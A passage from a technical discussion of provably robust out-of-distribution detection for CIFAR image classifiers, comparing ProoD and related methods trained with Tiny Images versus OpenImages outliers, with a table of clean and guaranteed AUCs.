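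For this outlier, 1,000 copies might well be enough. Using fewer copies raises the ceiling more for outliers with very low scores. With a sample average of 0.01, the ceiling rises from 0.14 with 10,000 copies to 0.26 with 1,000. One compromise would be to start with 1,000 copies and use 10,000 new ones only for outliers whose ceiling is slightly above the threshold. The two tests would have to share the allowed failure probability.

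This saving applies only to certificates on a test set. When deployed, the smoothed detector still needs many forward passes for every incoming image, whereas ProoD needs one through each of its two networks.

### Dependence on training outliers

GOOD and ProoD both depend on training outliers. For CIFAR, these usually come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew after other researchers raised concerns about its offensive labels. Outlier exposure never uses the labels, but Meinke and colleagues supported the withdrawal and published their Tiny Images results only for comparison with earlier work.

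Switching to OpenImages affected clean detection and guarantees differently. The table lists CIFAR-10 AUCs in percent, with ProoD's bias shift set to 3 in both cases.

| Test outliers | Detector and measure | Trained with Tiny Images | Trained with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | OE, clean AUC | 96.1 | 91.1 |
| | ProoD, clean AUC | 96.0 | 89.8 |
| | Discriminator, GAUC | 61.0 | 57.1 |
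| | ProoD, GAUC | 41.9 | 46.1 |
| Smooth noise | Discriminator, GAUC | 71.5 | 49.7 |
| | ProoD, GAUC | 55.8 | 38.2 |

On CIFAR-100 images, ProoD's guarantee improves even though its discriminator gets worse. The classifier must therefore be losing less of the discriminator's guarantee, probably because Tiny Images, which contains photographs of CIFAR-10 objects, lowers confidence on in-distribution images more than OpenImages does.

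The loss in clean detection is larger when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers. Outlier exposure reaches 83.9% with Tiny Images but only 77.4% with OpenImages, slightly below an ordinary network's 77.7%.

Part of the reason may be how the images were made. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, whereas Meinke and colleagues shrank the OpenImages photographs themselves. After training with OpenImages, the CIFAR-10 classifier separates held-out OpenImages photographs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 99.7%, but reaches only 93.6% on Tiny Images. This is consistent with the network having partly learned to recognise traces of the shrinking rather than the content of the pictures. However, the collections also differ in content, so the results cannot show whether the shrinking caused the gap.

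The guarantees may not require a large collection of training outliers. When Franco and colleagues retrained ProoD for CIFAR-10 with only 50,000 images from OpenImages, its average guaranteed AUC over their eight test sets was 63.4%, compared with 59.6% for the published model. Clean AUC fell from 98.7% to 96.9%, so clean detection may depend more on a large collection than the guarantees do. However, they also changed other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of outliers.
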